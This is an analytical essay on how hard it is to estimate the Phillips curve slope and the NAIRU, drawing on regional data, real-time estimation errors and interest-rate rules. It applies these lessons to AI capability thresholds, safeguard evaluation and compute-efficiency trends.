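If the bank does nothing, a regression finds the true slope, because inflation averages 2.5 percent when unemployment is 4 percent and 1.5 percent when it is 6. If the bank cancels all demand shocks, unemployment never moves and there is no slope to estimate. Under the last policy, which cancels 60 percent of the demand shocks, the regression line is exactly flat, although the true slope is still 0.5. If that bank also cancelled the remaining 40 percent, the line would slope the wrong way, with higher inflation when unemployment is higher.

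If someone took the flat line as proof that unemployment doesn't matter and persuaded the bank to stop responding, inflation would swing between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. The flat line also doesn't prove that the threshold is real, because with unemployment fixed at 5 percent, inflation would be 2.4, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.6 percent whether the slope was 0.5 or zero.

Waiting for more national data helps very little. If the central bank cancels 90 percent of each demand shock and ignores supply shocks, unemployment varies a tenth as much as it otherwise would, and economists need a hundred times as many years of data to estimate the slope as precisely. Hazell and colleagues cite a review which found that reasonable changes in data and method produce national estimates centred roughly on zero, so an estimate is about as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

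### One interest rate for every state

The Federal Reserve sets a single interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset a slump in Texas without overheating Illinois. Nakamura (2022), one of Hazell's co-authors, used these two states in a talk to explain how regional data help. If Texas goes into recession and Illinois does not, economists can ask how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois.

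In the example above, suppose the bank keeps national unemployment at 5 percent, but it is 6 percent in Texas and 4 percent in Illinois. If a supply shock adds 0.4 points to inflation in both states, inflation is 1.9 percent in Texas and 2.9 percent in Illinois. Inflation differs by one point and unemployment by two, which gives the true slope of 0.5. The supply shock and expected inflation are the same in both states, so they cancel out.

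Hazell and colleagues first had to build the price data, because the government did not publish price indexes for states. They used individual prices that government staff collected in shops and other outlets from 1978 to 2018, except for a 26-month gap in the late 1980s. They concentrated on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because firms often set one national price for goods they ship across the country. Those prices would not respond to local unemployment even if the national slope were steep.

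One of their regressions has the form

inflation in a state = state effect + quarter effect − ψ × (unemployment a year earlier) − δ × (relative price of local goods a year earlier) + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states. The quarter effect removes whatever all states share in a given quarter, including the national interest rate, an oil shock that hits them equally, and beliefs about long-run inflation. The remaining variation is how far each state's inflation is above or below its usual level, compared with other states in the same quarter.

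Local supply shocks could still distort the result, so they also used an instrument, a variable that affects unemployment but is unrelated to those shocks. Their instrument was national demand for each state's main products. When that demand grows, the state's workers earn more and eat out more, so an oil boom raises demand for restaurant meals in Texas. The instrument works as long as the boom doesn't raise restaurants' other costs more in Texas than in Illinois.

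With the instrument, ψ is 0.34, so an extra point of unemployment in a state goes with local inflation about a third of a point lower. Without it, ψ is 0.11. The two differ because ψ depends on how long people expect high unemployment to last, and the instrument picks out longer-lasting changes. Hazell and colleagues therefore prefer another measure, κ, which is the effect of one quarter's unemployment on that quarter's inflation when expected future inflation stays the same. If unemployment fades at a steady rate, the two are related by

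ψ = κ/(1 − βρ)

where β is the weight firms give to the next quarter (0.99) and ρ is the share of a rise in unemployment that survives into the next quarter. If ρ is 0.9, ψ is about nine times κ. This explains why earlier regional studies, which mostly estimated ψ, seemed to find a much steeper curve than national studies did.

They estimate κ at 0.0062 with or without the instrument, more than two standard errors above zero. Without the state and quarter effects, the same data give −0.0037, which has the wrong sign. The 0.0062 estimate is small partly because it leaves out housing, where they find a slope about four times as steep, and counts only one quarter. When they add rents and allow for how long national unemployment usually stays high, their estimates imply that one extra percentage point of unemployment holds yearly core inflation about 0.34 points below its expected long-run level.

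### The change after 1990 and the disinflation of the 1980s

Hazell and colleagues split their data at the end of 1990. Without quarter effects, κ, the slope of the Phillips curve, falls from 0.0278 to 0.0002, so the curve appears to have become almost flat. With quarter effects, κ falls only from 0.0107 to 0.0050, and the difference is not statistically significant. The standard errors, 0.0080 and 0.0040, are large enough that the true slope might not have changed at all or might have fallen much further. The regional data therefore no longer show a collapse once quarter effects are included, but they don't establish that the slope was constant.

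They attribute the apparent collapse to changes in expectations. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply. Unemployment rose, and people gradually became convinced that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low. The resulting fall in inflation looks like an effect of unemployment in national data, which makes the curve look steep. Since about 1998, long-run expectations have stayed close to 2 percent, and this distortion has disappeared. National data can therefore exaggerate the slope in one period and hide it in another.

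Core inflation fell from 10 percent in 1981 to 4 percent in 1986. Hazell and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the drop to a fall of about 4 points in expected long-run inflation over the same years. They calculate that the rise in unemployment of about 5 points between 1979 and 1982 lowered inflation by only about 2 points. Wren-Lewis had cited the early 1980s as evidence that unemployment restrains inflation. On these estimates it did, but most of the fall came from lower expected inflation. They reach the same conclusion in the version published in 2022.

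### What regional estimates leave out

A regional comparison measures the slope but gives almost no information about U*, because if the NAIRU falls by a point in every state at once, the quarter effect absorbs the change. When Hazell and colleagues compare their slope with national inflation, they take the natural rate from the Congressional Budget Office. They find essentially no missing inflation in the late 1990s or late 2010s, but that result already allows the natural rate to move. Their work is good evidence against a zero slope, and so against the simplest version of a mistaken threshold, but a central bank can't use it to determine whether the danger starts at 4 percent unemployment or 6 percent.

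The quarter effect also removes the influence of national inflation expectations from the estimate. If low unemployment persuaded the whole country that inflation would stay high, the effect on inflation could be much larger than the regional slope implies.

Converting a regional slope into a national one requires a model, and different models call for different price data. In the model of Hazell and colleagues, only the prices of local goods give the national slope, and a state's overall price index would understate it. *Inflation Since COVID* (Cerrato and Gitti, 2022) assumes a different chain of production, in which a metropolitan area's overall index gives the national slope directly. Both models assume that workers do not move between regions, although some do leave places where jobs are scarce.

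### Inflation after 2021

The pandemic tested the idea that the Phillips curve had always been fairly flat. Cerrato and Gitti compared 21 metropolitan areas and found that the slope fell to zero between March 2020 and February 2021. From March 2021 it was more than three times as steep as before the pandemic. Someone who rejected the curve based on the first period would have done so just as it became more important again.

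The estimated slope of the Phillips curve after March 2021 is 0.85. The gap between unemployment and its efficient level narrowed by 1.7 percentage points by September 2022, so demand accounts for about 1.4 points of the 5.6-point rise in inflation. A 2023 update puts demand's share at 25 to 38 percent. Even on these estimates, which make the curve unusually steep, most of the rise came from supply shocks and expectations.

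The steepening could be a structural break or a bend in the curve. Gitti (2024), in *Nonlinearities in the Regional Phillips Curve with Labor Market Tightness*, argues for a bend. She finds that the slope almost triples when a metropolitan area's labour market tightness (vacancies per unemployed worker) exceeds that area's average. If that is right, we can learn little about tight labour markets from years of evidence from slack ones.

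Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, doubt that the bend is real. Their city data show a clear bend, but it disappears when they add time effects, even though tightness still differs a good deal between cities. In national data, the bend disappears when they control for households' or firms' inflation expectations, but remains when they use expert forecasts, which barely moved as inflation rose sharply. They suspect that higher expected inflation after the supply shocks made the curve look bent. Gitti's estimates also include time effects, along with an instrument and a kink at a particular point, so the disagreement is not settled. The disagreement matters for policy because a bend would give central banks something close to a real threshold.

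### Safeguards and quiet years

AI developers create a similar problem when they add safeguards at a capability threshold. In the constructed model of AI harm, the threshold is 20 points of capability, where harm reaches $90 million a year. Suppose a developer releases a 30-point AI system with safeguards, and harm stays at $90 million. The table gives two explanations. Capability above 20 points may make attacks more successful while the safeguards stop two-thirds of them, or it may not help attackers at all, in which case there is no added harm for the safeguards to prevent.

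| Model in use | Yearly harm if extra capability is dangerous | Yearly harm if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points, no safeguards | $90 million | $90 million |
| 30 points, with safeguards | $90 million | $90 million |
| 30 points, no safeguards | $270 million | $90 million |

Only the last row distinguishes them, and a developer who always follows its own policy never produces the data for that row. The quiet years are therefore no evidence of whether the threshold was too low or right.

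Crediting safeguards with every attack that doesn't happen would be circular, so a developer needs separate evidence that safeguards hinder users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners doing biology tasks on computers, found that safeguards hardly hindered them. If that also holds for people trying to cause harm, safeguards can't be the main reason beginners have not used those models in attacks.

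### The same capability with and without safeguards

The most direct test would give one group a model with its safeguards, a second group the same model without them, and a third group no AI. A difference between the second and third groups would show that the capability matters, and a difference between the first and second would show what the safeguards do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one trial close to this design. Anthropic ran it in 2024 with 30 experts in three groups, using an ordinary version of Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version trained to help without refusing. The trial found no significant benefit from the model. Because even the unrestricted version made no clear difference, the trial can't show whether safeguards work, and 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

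Most trials don't compare safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, compares people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. If the model group does no better, the model may be unable to help, or it may have refused to.

Researchers can also measure how safeguards affect a model's answers. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested extra filters on models that already refuse some biology questions. In one study, two of six combinations met Mahato's criteria, and both used a Claude Opus model. The model's provider already intervened 55 percentage points more often on risky questions than on matched harmless ones. The added filters reduced that gap by 4.3 points in one case and left it unchanged in the other, so a test of final answers alone would have wrongly attributed the provider's interventions to the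 added filters. Mahato did not measure real-world harm, and none of his automated checkers was reliable enough to show what dangerous information remained in the answers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, allow a comparison outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says their safeguards are much easier to remove than those of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A capability therefore tends to appear first in models with safeguards and, a few months later, in models whose safeguards attackers can remove. If harm stays level after the closed release and jumps after the open one, the capability was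 probably dangerous and the safeguards were preventing the harm. If harm stays level after both, the capability is probably less dangerous than the developer feared.

Several things could make this comparison unreliable. Defenders can use the months in between to repair their systems, so the open model meets stronger defences. Everyone can download it on the same day, which leaves no unaffected region to serve as a comparison, as Illinois did. Attackers may also take months to switch tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that nobody has measured how much harm comes from attackers who could act only because a model became public.

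Developers also choose which models to release openly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, gave extra weight to how much the models would add to existing tools, because it would have little power to intervene afterwards. Developers who check this carefully will tend to hold back the models that look most dangerous, so a lack of harm from released models is weak evidence about the models they kept closed.

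The number of attacks limits what anyone could learn from comparing regions. In the constructed model, 1,000 attempts a year against 30-point AI would produce about 4.5 successes in six months with safeguards and 13.5 without. That difference is just large enough to detect, so the method could work for ordinary computer crime, but it would hardly work for rare catastrophes.

No known study compares real attacks from the same capability with and without safeguards. The closest is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses staggered access. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk compared these firms, before and after the launch, mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's existing rules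 excluded.

The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. Much of that fall comes from the increase in disclosures, because the number of exploited flaws did not change and doubling the number disclosed would by itself halve the share. The result is still useful because it suggests that publishing so many more flaws did not help attackers, as it could have.

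The comparison group was also somewhat affected, because independent researchers who had searched the Glasswing firms' software moved to other companies' products. This probably makes the measured difference in disclosures too small. More importantly, Mosk compares early access with no access, and the people who had access were defenders. To learn what safeguards prevent, researchers would need the same records for a model available to attackers, from before and after attackers could get it without safeguards.

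## Estimates made at the time and the cost of their errors

Central banks set interest rates before anyone has the data that would show where the NAIRU was. The table compares what American officials believed at the time with estimates the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published in February 2026. The CBO calls the natural rate the "noncyclical rate". FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the CBO's figure for every quarter since 1949 in the series *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment*.

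| Date | Official estimate at the time | CBO's 2026 estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.0 (the president's economic advisers) | 5.9 | −1.9 |
| 1995 | 6.0 (CBO) | 5.4 | +0.6 |
| 2000 | 5.2 (CBO) | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| January 2012 | 5.6 (Federal Reserve) | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| December 2019 | 4.1 (Federal Reserve) | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| March 2022 | 3.85 (Federal Reserve) | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| June 2026 | 4.15 (Federal Reserve) | 4.4 | −0.2 |

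The CBO's figures are estimates too. Only the rows for 1995 and 2000 compare two estimates from the same institution, so the differences in the other rows partly reflect disagreement between institutions.

### Too low in the 1970s, too high in the 1990s

The 4 percent figure for 1970 comes from Herbert Stein, an adviser to President Nixon. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) quotes his later recollection of aiming for a natural rate "which we thought to be 4 percent". Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, later concluded that 4 percent had been too low. Some economists had already moved away from that figure. Robert Hall wrote in 1970 that most economists put the rate between 4 and 5 percent, and simulations with the Federal Reserve's own model in 1971 implied 4.5 percent.

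Unemployment was about 5 percent in 1970. That was a point above the NAIRU for anyone who put it at 4 percent, but almost a point below it on the CBO's current estimate. The size of the mistake is still uncertain. Orphanides and Williams list eleven later estimates for 1970, which range from 4.2 to 6.5 percent with a median of 5.0. All of them are above 4 percent, so officials' estimate was probably too low, but the error could have been anything from 0.2 to 2.5 points.

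In the 1990s, by contrast, estimates of the natural rate were too high. Transcripts from 1994 and 1995 show that some members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, and some Federal Reserve staff, put it at around 6 percent. The CBO's published figure was 6.0 percent in 1995, 5.8 from 1996 to 1998, 5.6 in 1999 and 5.2 in 2000. By 2002 the CBO had concluded that the rate had been 5.3 percent in 1995 and 5.2 ever since. The CBO had taken about five years to recognise a change that it later dated to before 1996.

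Private forecasters lowered their NAIRU estimates faster, but perhaps too far. Their median estimate fell from 5.65 percent in 1996 to 4.5 percent in 2000, when unemployment was 4.0 percent, then rose to 5.1 percent by 2002. An estimate that follows unemployment down and up again is of little help to a central bank, because unemployment will always appear to be near the right level.

### Sixteen reductions in a row

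Since 2009, Federal Reserve officials have regularly published the unemployment rate they expect the economy to return to in the long run. FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* tracks the midpoint of their central range, which excludes the three highest and three lowest projections. The midpoint rose from 4.9 percent in early 2009 to 5.6 percent in late 2011, after a severe recession. From September 2013 to December 2019, it fell sixteen times and never rose, ending at 4.1 percent.

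Orphanides and Williams point out that long-lasting errors don't by themselves show that officials were using their information badly, because it takes years of data to recognise a change in the natural rate. A long run of revisions in one direction is stronger evidence that they were, because if each estimate had used everything known at the time, the next revision would have been about as likely to go up as down. Changes in the committee's membership could explain part of the run, and many people would have noticed it only afterwards. But by 2016 an official could reasonably have asked whether to make the next few reductions to the estimate all at once.

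Doing so could have made the error larger. The midpoint was 4.85 percent in 2016, and the CBO now puts that year's rate at about 4.6 percent. On the CBO's figures, an official who had moved straight to the 2019 midpoint of 4.1 percent would have gone from an estimate about 0.25 percentage points too high to one about 0.5 points too low.

### How large the revisions are

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, studied the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend. This gap is closely related to the unemployment gap, U − U*. By Okun's law, a common rule of thumb, one percentage point of unemployment corresponds to about 2 percent of output.

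For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, they estimated the US output gap with eight methods, using only the figures the government had published by then. They compared the results with estimates made from the data of early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves and persisted from quarter to quarter. The correlation between the early and later estimates was 0.49 for the Hodrick-Prescott filter and 0.89 for the best methods.

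Orphanides and van Norden repeated the exercise with governments' revised output figures, still using only the data up to each quarter. Most of the error remained, so the revisions were not its main cause. When output falls, it may have dropped below its trend for a while, or the trend itself may have slowed, and often only data from later quarters show which. Methods that also used inflation did no better.

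Official estimates had the same problem. In the 1980s and early 1990s, revisions to Federal Reserve staff estimates of the output gap were typically 2.84 percent of output, larger than the gap's own standard deviation of 2.44 percent. By Okun's law, a revision of that size corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points of unemployment.

A 2016 study by Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd found that the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of the output gap had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, show that most of this improvement depended on which later figures were treated as final. For 1994 to 2006, the typical revision was 0.53 times the standard deviation of the gap when measured against the staff's October 2008 figures, but 0.92 times when measured against their December 2016 figures, because the staff had revised their estimates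 for those years after the financial crisis. The largest revisions generally came after recessions and changed estimates going back as much as two decades. Even measured against the later figures, the estimates no longer consistently overstated how far output was below its trend, as they had in the 1980s.

Hindsight also makes the Phillips curve look more useful than it was. Orphanides and van Norden's *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* finds that many output gaps estimated after the fact appear to predict inflation well, but the same methods do much worse with the data available at the time. An economist who tests a threshold with revised data is therefore using estimates that policymakers did not have.

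Orphanides and Williams find smaller errors for the natural rate of unemployment itself. The difference between estimates made at the time and later ones has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the method. Allowing for the possibility that policymakers also chose the wrong method raises it to as much as 1.3. At the persistence they estimate for their main method, half of an error remains more than three years later. They also tried to find the best method by comparing inflation forecasts. Including the unemployment gap improved the forecasts somewhat, but all the estimates of the natural rate did about equally well, and so did a constant rate.

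### The inflation of 2021 to 2026

American consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and was 3.0 percent a year later. Unemployment was 3.6 percent in both months. Federal Reserve officials did not foresee the surge, and their estimate of long-run unemployment did not help them anticipate it. They lowered the estimate from 4.05 percent in September 2021 to 3.85 percent in March 2022, while inflation was climbing, and raised it back to 4.05 percent that September.

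A stable NAIRU cannot account for these figures. If U* was 4.4 percent, as the CBO now estimates, unemployment was 0.8 points below it in June 2022. Even with the steep slope of 0.85 that Cerrato and Gitti estimate for the period, that gap adds about 0.7 points to inflation. U* would have had to be about 10 percent to explain the whole 5.6-point rise they report.

Richard Crump and co-authors argued that U* did rise for a time, though by much less than that, and that supply shocks also contributed. The CBO had used a similar idea after 2008, when it kept a separate short-term natural rate that included structural problems it considered temporary. A temporary rise would explain why inflation came down without a recession, because U* could fall back towards unemployment without unemployment having to rise. But this explanation needs evidence from outside the inflation figures that employers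 and workers had more trouble finding each other.

Several economists, including Lawrence Summers, had concluded that job vacancies measured the pressure on wages better than unemployment did. In the second quarter of 2022 there were 1.9 vacancies for every unemployed person, compared with an average of 0.57 from 2001 to mid-2021, according to *In the Footsteps of Ptolemy*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. If vacancies were the better measure, employers could relieve the pressure by withdrawing vacancies instead of dismissing staff. This account overlaps with Crump's, since one would also expect unusually many vacancies at a given unemployment rate if U* had risen. But Crump's account implies that a central bank should update the threshold, while the vacancy account implies that it should watch a different indicator.

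The INET article argues that the vacancy ratio exaggerated the pressure. Many Americans were leaving jobs for better or safer ones after the pandemic, and each move opened a vacancy without making anyone unemployed. Adding these job-changers to the number of available workers lowers the ratio considerably, although it stays above its historical average. The article also treats the readings from 2021 to 2023 as outliers because they lie far outside the earlier range. This argument is weaker because an exceptionally tight labour market would also produce exceptional readings.

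Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the initial surge in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods such as cars. They thought the tight labour market had mattered little at first but would have a more lasting effect. If they are right, inflation should fall as the shocks fade, with little or no rise in unemployment, and most of the fall by mid-2023 fits that prediction. Cerrato and Gitti's view is similar, since they also found that demand explained only the smaller part of the rise.

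The INET article argues that the episode discredits the whole framework. The CBO's estimates showed output below its potential in almost every quarter from early 2021 to mid-2023. Long-run inflation expectations hardly moved in surveys. Pay rose more slowly than prices for six quarters from the spring of 2021, which makes it hard to blame workers for starting the inflation. The article says that when these indicators failed, economists added new ones to save the theory, as astronomers once added epicycles to save the idea that the planets circle the earth.

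Part of this argument is circular. The article calculates the unemployment gap from the CBO's natural rate, so its finding that the labour market was not overheating assumes that U* had not risen, which is the point in dispute. The complaint about new indicators is harder to dismiss. The vacancy ratio had a respectable theory behind it before 2021, but many economists came to prefer it only after unemployment had failed as a warning sign. The ratio would be more convincing if it also worked in a later episode.

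Inflation has since picked up again, to 3.8 percent in August 2026, higher than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). This figure is the yearly rise in the price index for consumer spending, which the Federal Reserve aims to keep at 2 percent. A change of method would have made it 3.6. Unemployment was 4.1 percent. The staff blamed mainly tariffs, energy and other input costs, and technology goods made more expensive by the construction of AI data centres. Two measures of pay were growing at 3.3 and 3.1 percent a year, more slowly than a year before. An overheated labour market should have made pay grow faster, so supply shocks again look like the better explanation. But inflation has been above target for more than five years, which is a long time for a series of temporary shocks.

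The official estimates of the threshold imply little overheating anyway. The midpoint of Federal Reserve officials' projections of it was 4.15 percent in June 2026, almost exactly the actual unemployment rate. The CBO put the noncyclical rate at 4.4 percent for 2026, and CBO (2026) projects that it will drift down to 4.2 percent by 2032. The CBO is still revising its estimates. Its figure for the end of 2025 was 4.31 percent on FRED in March 2025, and within twelve months it had raised that to 4.40 percent.

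In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, explained that the committee had decided underlying inflation was not moving towards its target clearly and fast enough (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). He said the labour market was in good shape, and his argument did not depend on whether the NAIRU was 4.1 or 4.4 percent.

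### Interest-rate rules that do not use the NAIRU

Economists compare ways of setting interest rates by writing each one as a formula and simulating what would happen if a central bank always followed it. The best known is the Taylor rule, proposed by John Taylor in 1993. With unemployment in place of output, it is

interest rate = natural interest rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) − 1.0 × (U − U*)

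The natural interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate at which unemployment stays at U*. It is as hard to observe as U*. A central bank that follows the rule and estimates U* one percentage point too low sets its interest rate one point too low. A later version of the rule responds twice as strongly to unemployment, so the same mistake makes the rate two points too low.

Staiger and colleagues had suggested responding to recent changes in unemployment instead. Orphanides and Williams tested this idea with a "difference rule":

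interest rate = last quarter's interest rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (U − last quarter's U)

If inflation is one point above target and unemployment has not changed, the bank raises its rate by 0.35 points. If unemployment has also dropped by 0.1 points, it adds another 0.6 points. The rule uses neither U* nor the natural interest rate. If the bank starts with the wrong interest rate, inflation stays away from the target, and the rule keeps adjusting the rate each quarter until the error is corrected.

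They simulated several rules in a model of the American economy estimated from data for 1969 to 2002. The simulated central bank misjudges both natural rates by nothing, by the historical amount, or by two or three times that amount. They score each rule with

loss = 0.2 × variance of inflation around its target + 0.8 × variance of (U − U*) + 0.05 × variance of changes in the interest rate

A lower loss is better. The "mixed" rules in the table respond to the level of unemployment, changes in unemployment, and last quarter's interest rate.

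| Rule | No errors | Historical errors | Twice as large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Taylor rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor rule tuned for no errors | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Mixed rule tuned for no errors | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Mixed rule tuned for historical errors | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

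A Taylor rule tuned for a central bank with perfect knowledge does slightly better than the original if the bank has that knowledge, but very badly if it doesn't. With estimation errors of the historical size, the tuned rule's loss is seven times as large as with no errors, and the standard deviation of inflation rises from about 2 percentage points to 7. This happens because the tuned rule reacts almost four times as strongly as the original to the estimated unemployment gap, which would be sensible if the estimate were accurate.

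Compared with the mixed rule tuned for no errors, the difference rule does 0.23 worse if the bank knows both natural rates and 3.25 better if the errors are of the historical size. If these were the only two possibilities, the bank should choose the difference rule whenever it put the chance of historical-size errors at 7 percent or more.

In this model, a rough estimate of the NAIRU still has some value as long as the bank responds to it only weakly. The mixed rule tuned for historical errors gives the level of unemployment about an eighth of the weight that the other mixed rule does. It does slightly better than the difference rule until errors reach about one and a half times their historical size.

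Orphanides and Williams use the same model to illustrate the 1970s. They let both natural rates rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years, while the bank takes much longer to notice. Under the original Taylor rule, inflation climbs to about 3 points above the target. Under the mixed rule tuned on the assumption of no errors, it climbs nearly 7 points and is still almost 3 points too high after seven years. Inflation also rises at first under the difference rule, but it returns to target much sooner. For the 1990s, they reverse the shock and let U* fall by 1.5 points. The same mixed rule then lowers inflation by almost 6 points, enough to make prices fall, while the difference rule keeps inflation fairly stable.

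American inflation stayed fairly stable in the late 1990s, which suggests that the Federal Reserve was not reacting strongly to its estimate of U*. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, said in 2000 that he was "decidedly doubtful" about the practical relevance of the NAIRU. Officials may also have lowered their private estimates sooner than the published ones. The simulation can explain the 1970s only if officials acted on the unemployment gap, which Orphanides and Williams acknowledge is controversial. Other economists blame officials for reacting too little to inflation, or for trying to lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation.

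### Where the difference rule fails

The result depends heavily on how people form expectations. In the main model, people look ahead and understand how the central bank behaves. Once the bank begins to raise rates, they expect further increases and lower inflation, which helps bring inflation down. Orphanides and Williams also tried a model in which inflation depends only on its own past and on unemployment. In that model, the difference rule has a loss of 5.13, compared with 2.19 for the mixed rule tuned for no errors. The difference rule does better only when errors are three times the historical size, and then only slightly. In models of this kind, a difference rule can destabilise the economy, because the bank keeps raising rates until inflation is back at the target, and by then rates are far too high.

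This weakens their account of the 1970s. Blanchard's estimates, described earlier, show that by 1978 each year's inflation carried over fully into the next, much as in the model where the difference rule does badly. The rule might therefore have worked worse in that decade than in their simulation. It should suit recent years better, since inflation had almost stopped carrying over by 2017. Even in the unfavourable model, the best policy responds less to the level of unemployment when errors are larger.

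The simulations also assume that the bank knows current inflation and unemployment exactly, that interest rates never get stuck at zero and, most importantly, that unemployment always affects inflation. The difference rule protects against a wrong U*, but it does not protect against a slope of zero, where unemployment has no effect on inflation.

A regulator or developer could apply the same idea to AI by responding to how much capability has risen since the last assessment, rather than to its distance from a fixed level. But the difference rule works without an estimate of U* because the bank can tell from monthly inflation figures when its interest rate is wrong. If the outcome is a rare catastrophe, there is no equivalent to the inflation term, so a rule based only on changes in capability would not correct safeguards that were too weak to begin with.

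### Unequal costs and the trigger

Orphanides and Williams find that a central bank loses more by underestimating its errors than by overestimating them. If a bank thinks its errors are equally likely to be any size from zero to twice the historical size, it should act almost as if they were at the top of that range. This is a reason to respond weakly to the threshold, but not to set it higher or lower, because their loss formula treats a point of unemployment below U* as just as bad as a point above.

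The direction of an error matters when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If U* has fallen and the bank acts on the old value, it keeps people out of work unnecessarily. In 1995, holding unemployment at 6.0 percent instead of 5.4 would have left about 800,000 more Americans without a job. If U* has risen and the bank ignores the change, inflation climbs, as it did in the 1970s.

The directions are reversed for AI capability. A developer who relies on an outdated threshold puts costly safeguards on harmless models if the true threshold has risen, and releases dangerous models without safeguards if it has fallen.

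A simple calculation shows how far unequal costs should shift the trigger, the level at which safeguards begin. Let T be the trigger and K* the true threshold, which is uncertain. Suppose that each point by which T is below K* costs c in needless safeguards, and each point by which it is above costs h in harm. Raising T by one small step saves c if K* is higher than T and costs h if K* is lower. The two balance when

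probability that K* is below T = c/(c + h)

Take the constructed model of AI harm, where K* is 20 points, and suppose that this estimate has a normally distributed error. The best trigger is then:

| Cost of harm relative to safeguards | Standard error of 5 points | Standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 9 times as high | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| 99 times as high | 8.4 | 15.3 |

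The shift grows with the uncertainty and with how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so better measurement lets a developer raise the trigger without taking more risk. If harm grows more than proportionally with the overshoot, as it does in the constructed model, the trigger should be even lower. Safeguards that keep a model from people who would use it to repair their systems raise c, so the trigger should then be higher.

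By the same reasoning, the trigger for unemployment should be above the best estimate of U* if excess inflation does more harm than needless unemployment, and below it if the reverse is true. Hysteresis would strengthen the case for a lower trigger, because people kept out of work needlessly may become harder to employ later.

A regulator who shifts a trigger in this way should publish the estimate of K* separately. With a trigger of 13.6 and an estimate of 20, the true threshold has a 90 percent chance of being above the trigger. Models will therefore usually pass 13.6 without doing serious harm, even if the estimate is exactly right. Someone who knows only the trigger could easily conclude that the threshold has moved, or that it never existed.

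## How much computing a given AI capability needs

In October 2023 a US executive order set a reporting limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for training AI models. Developers have since learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Of the possible causes of a shift in a compute threshold, this gain in efficiency is the best candidate for measurement, because researchers can estimate it without data on harm. They agree that efficiency has improved fast, but their estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from less than a factor of 2 to a factor of 60.

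### Estimating the fall

The simplest method is to fix a score on a test and compare the least compute needed to reach it in different years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early example. AlexNet was the best image classifier of 2012, and by 2019 developers could match it with a 44th of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

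Language models are harder to compare over long periods. Developers often keep their training compute secret, new models soon get nearly full marks on old tests, and newer models are usually larger as well as better designed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore ran a regression on 231 models of many sizes from 2012 to 2023. They scored each model by how badly it predicted the next piece of text in standard collections, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. In simplified notation, their equation is

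prediction error = A/(N × pᵗ)^α + B/(D × qᵗ)^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The constants A, B, α and β describe how the error shrinks as models and datasets grow. Each year, better methods make a model perform as if it were p times larger and had been trained on q times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of p × q a year. The estimated halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

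The equation assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, that they help small and large models equally, and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Compute and methods also improved together over these years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that some developers clearly have better methods than others. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

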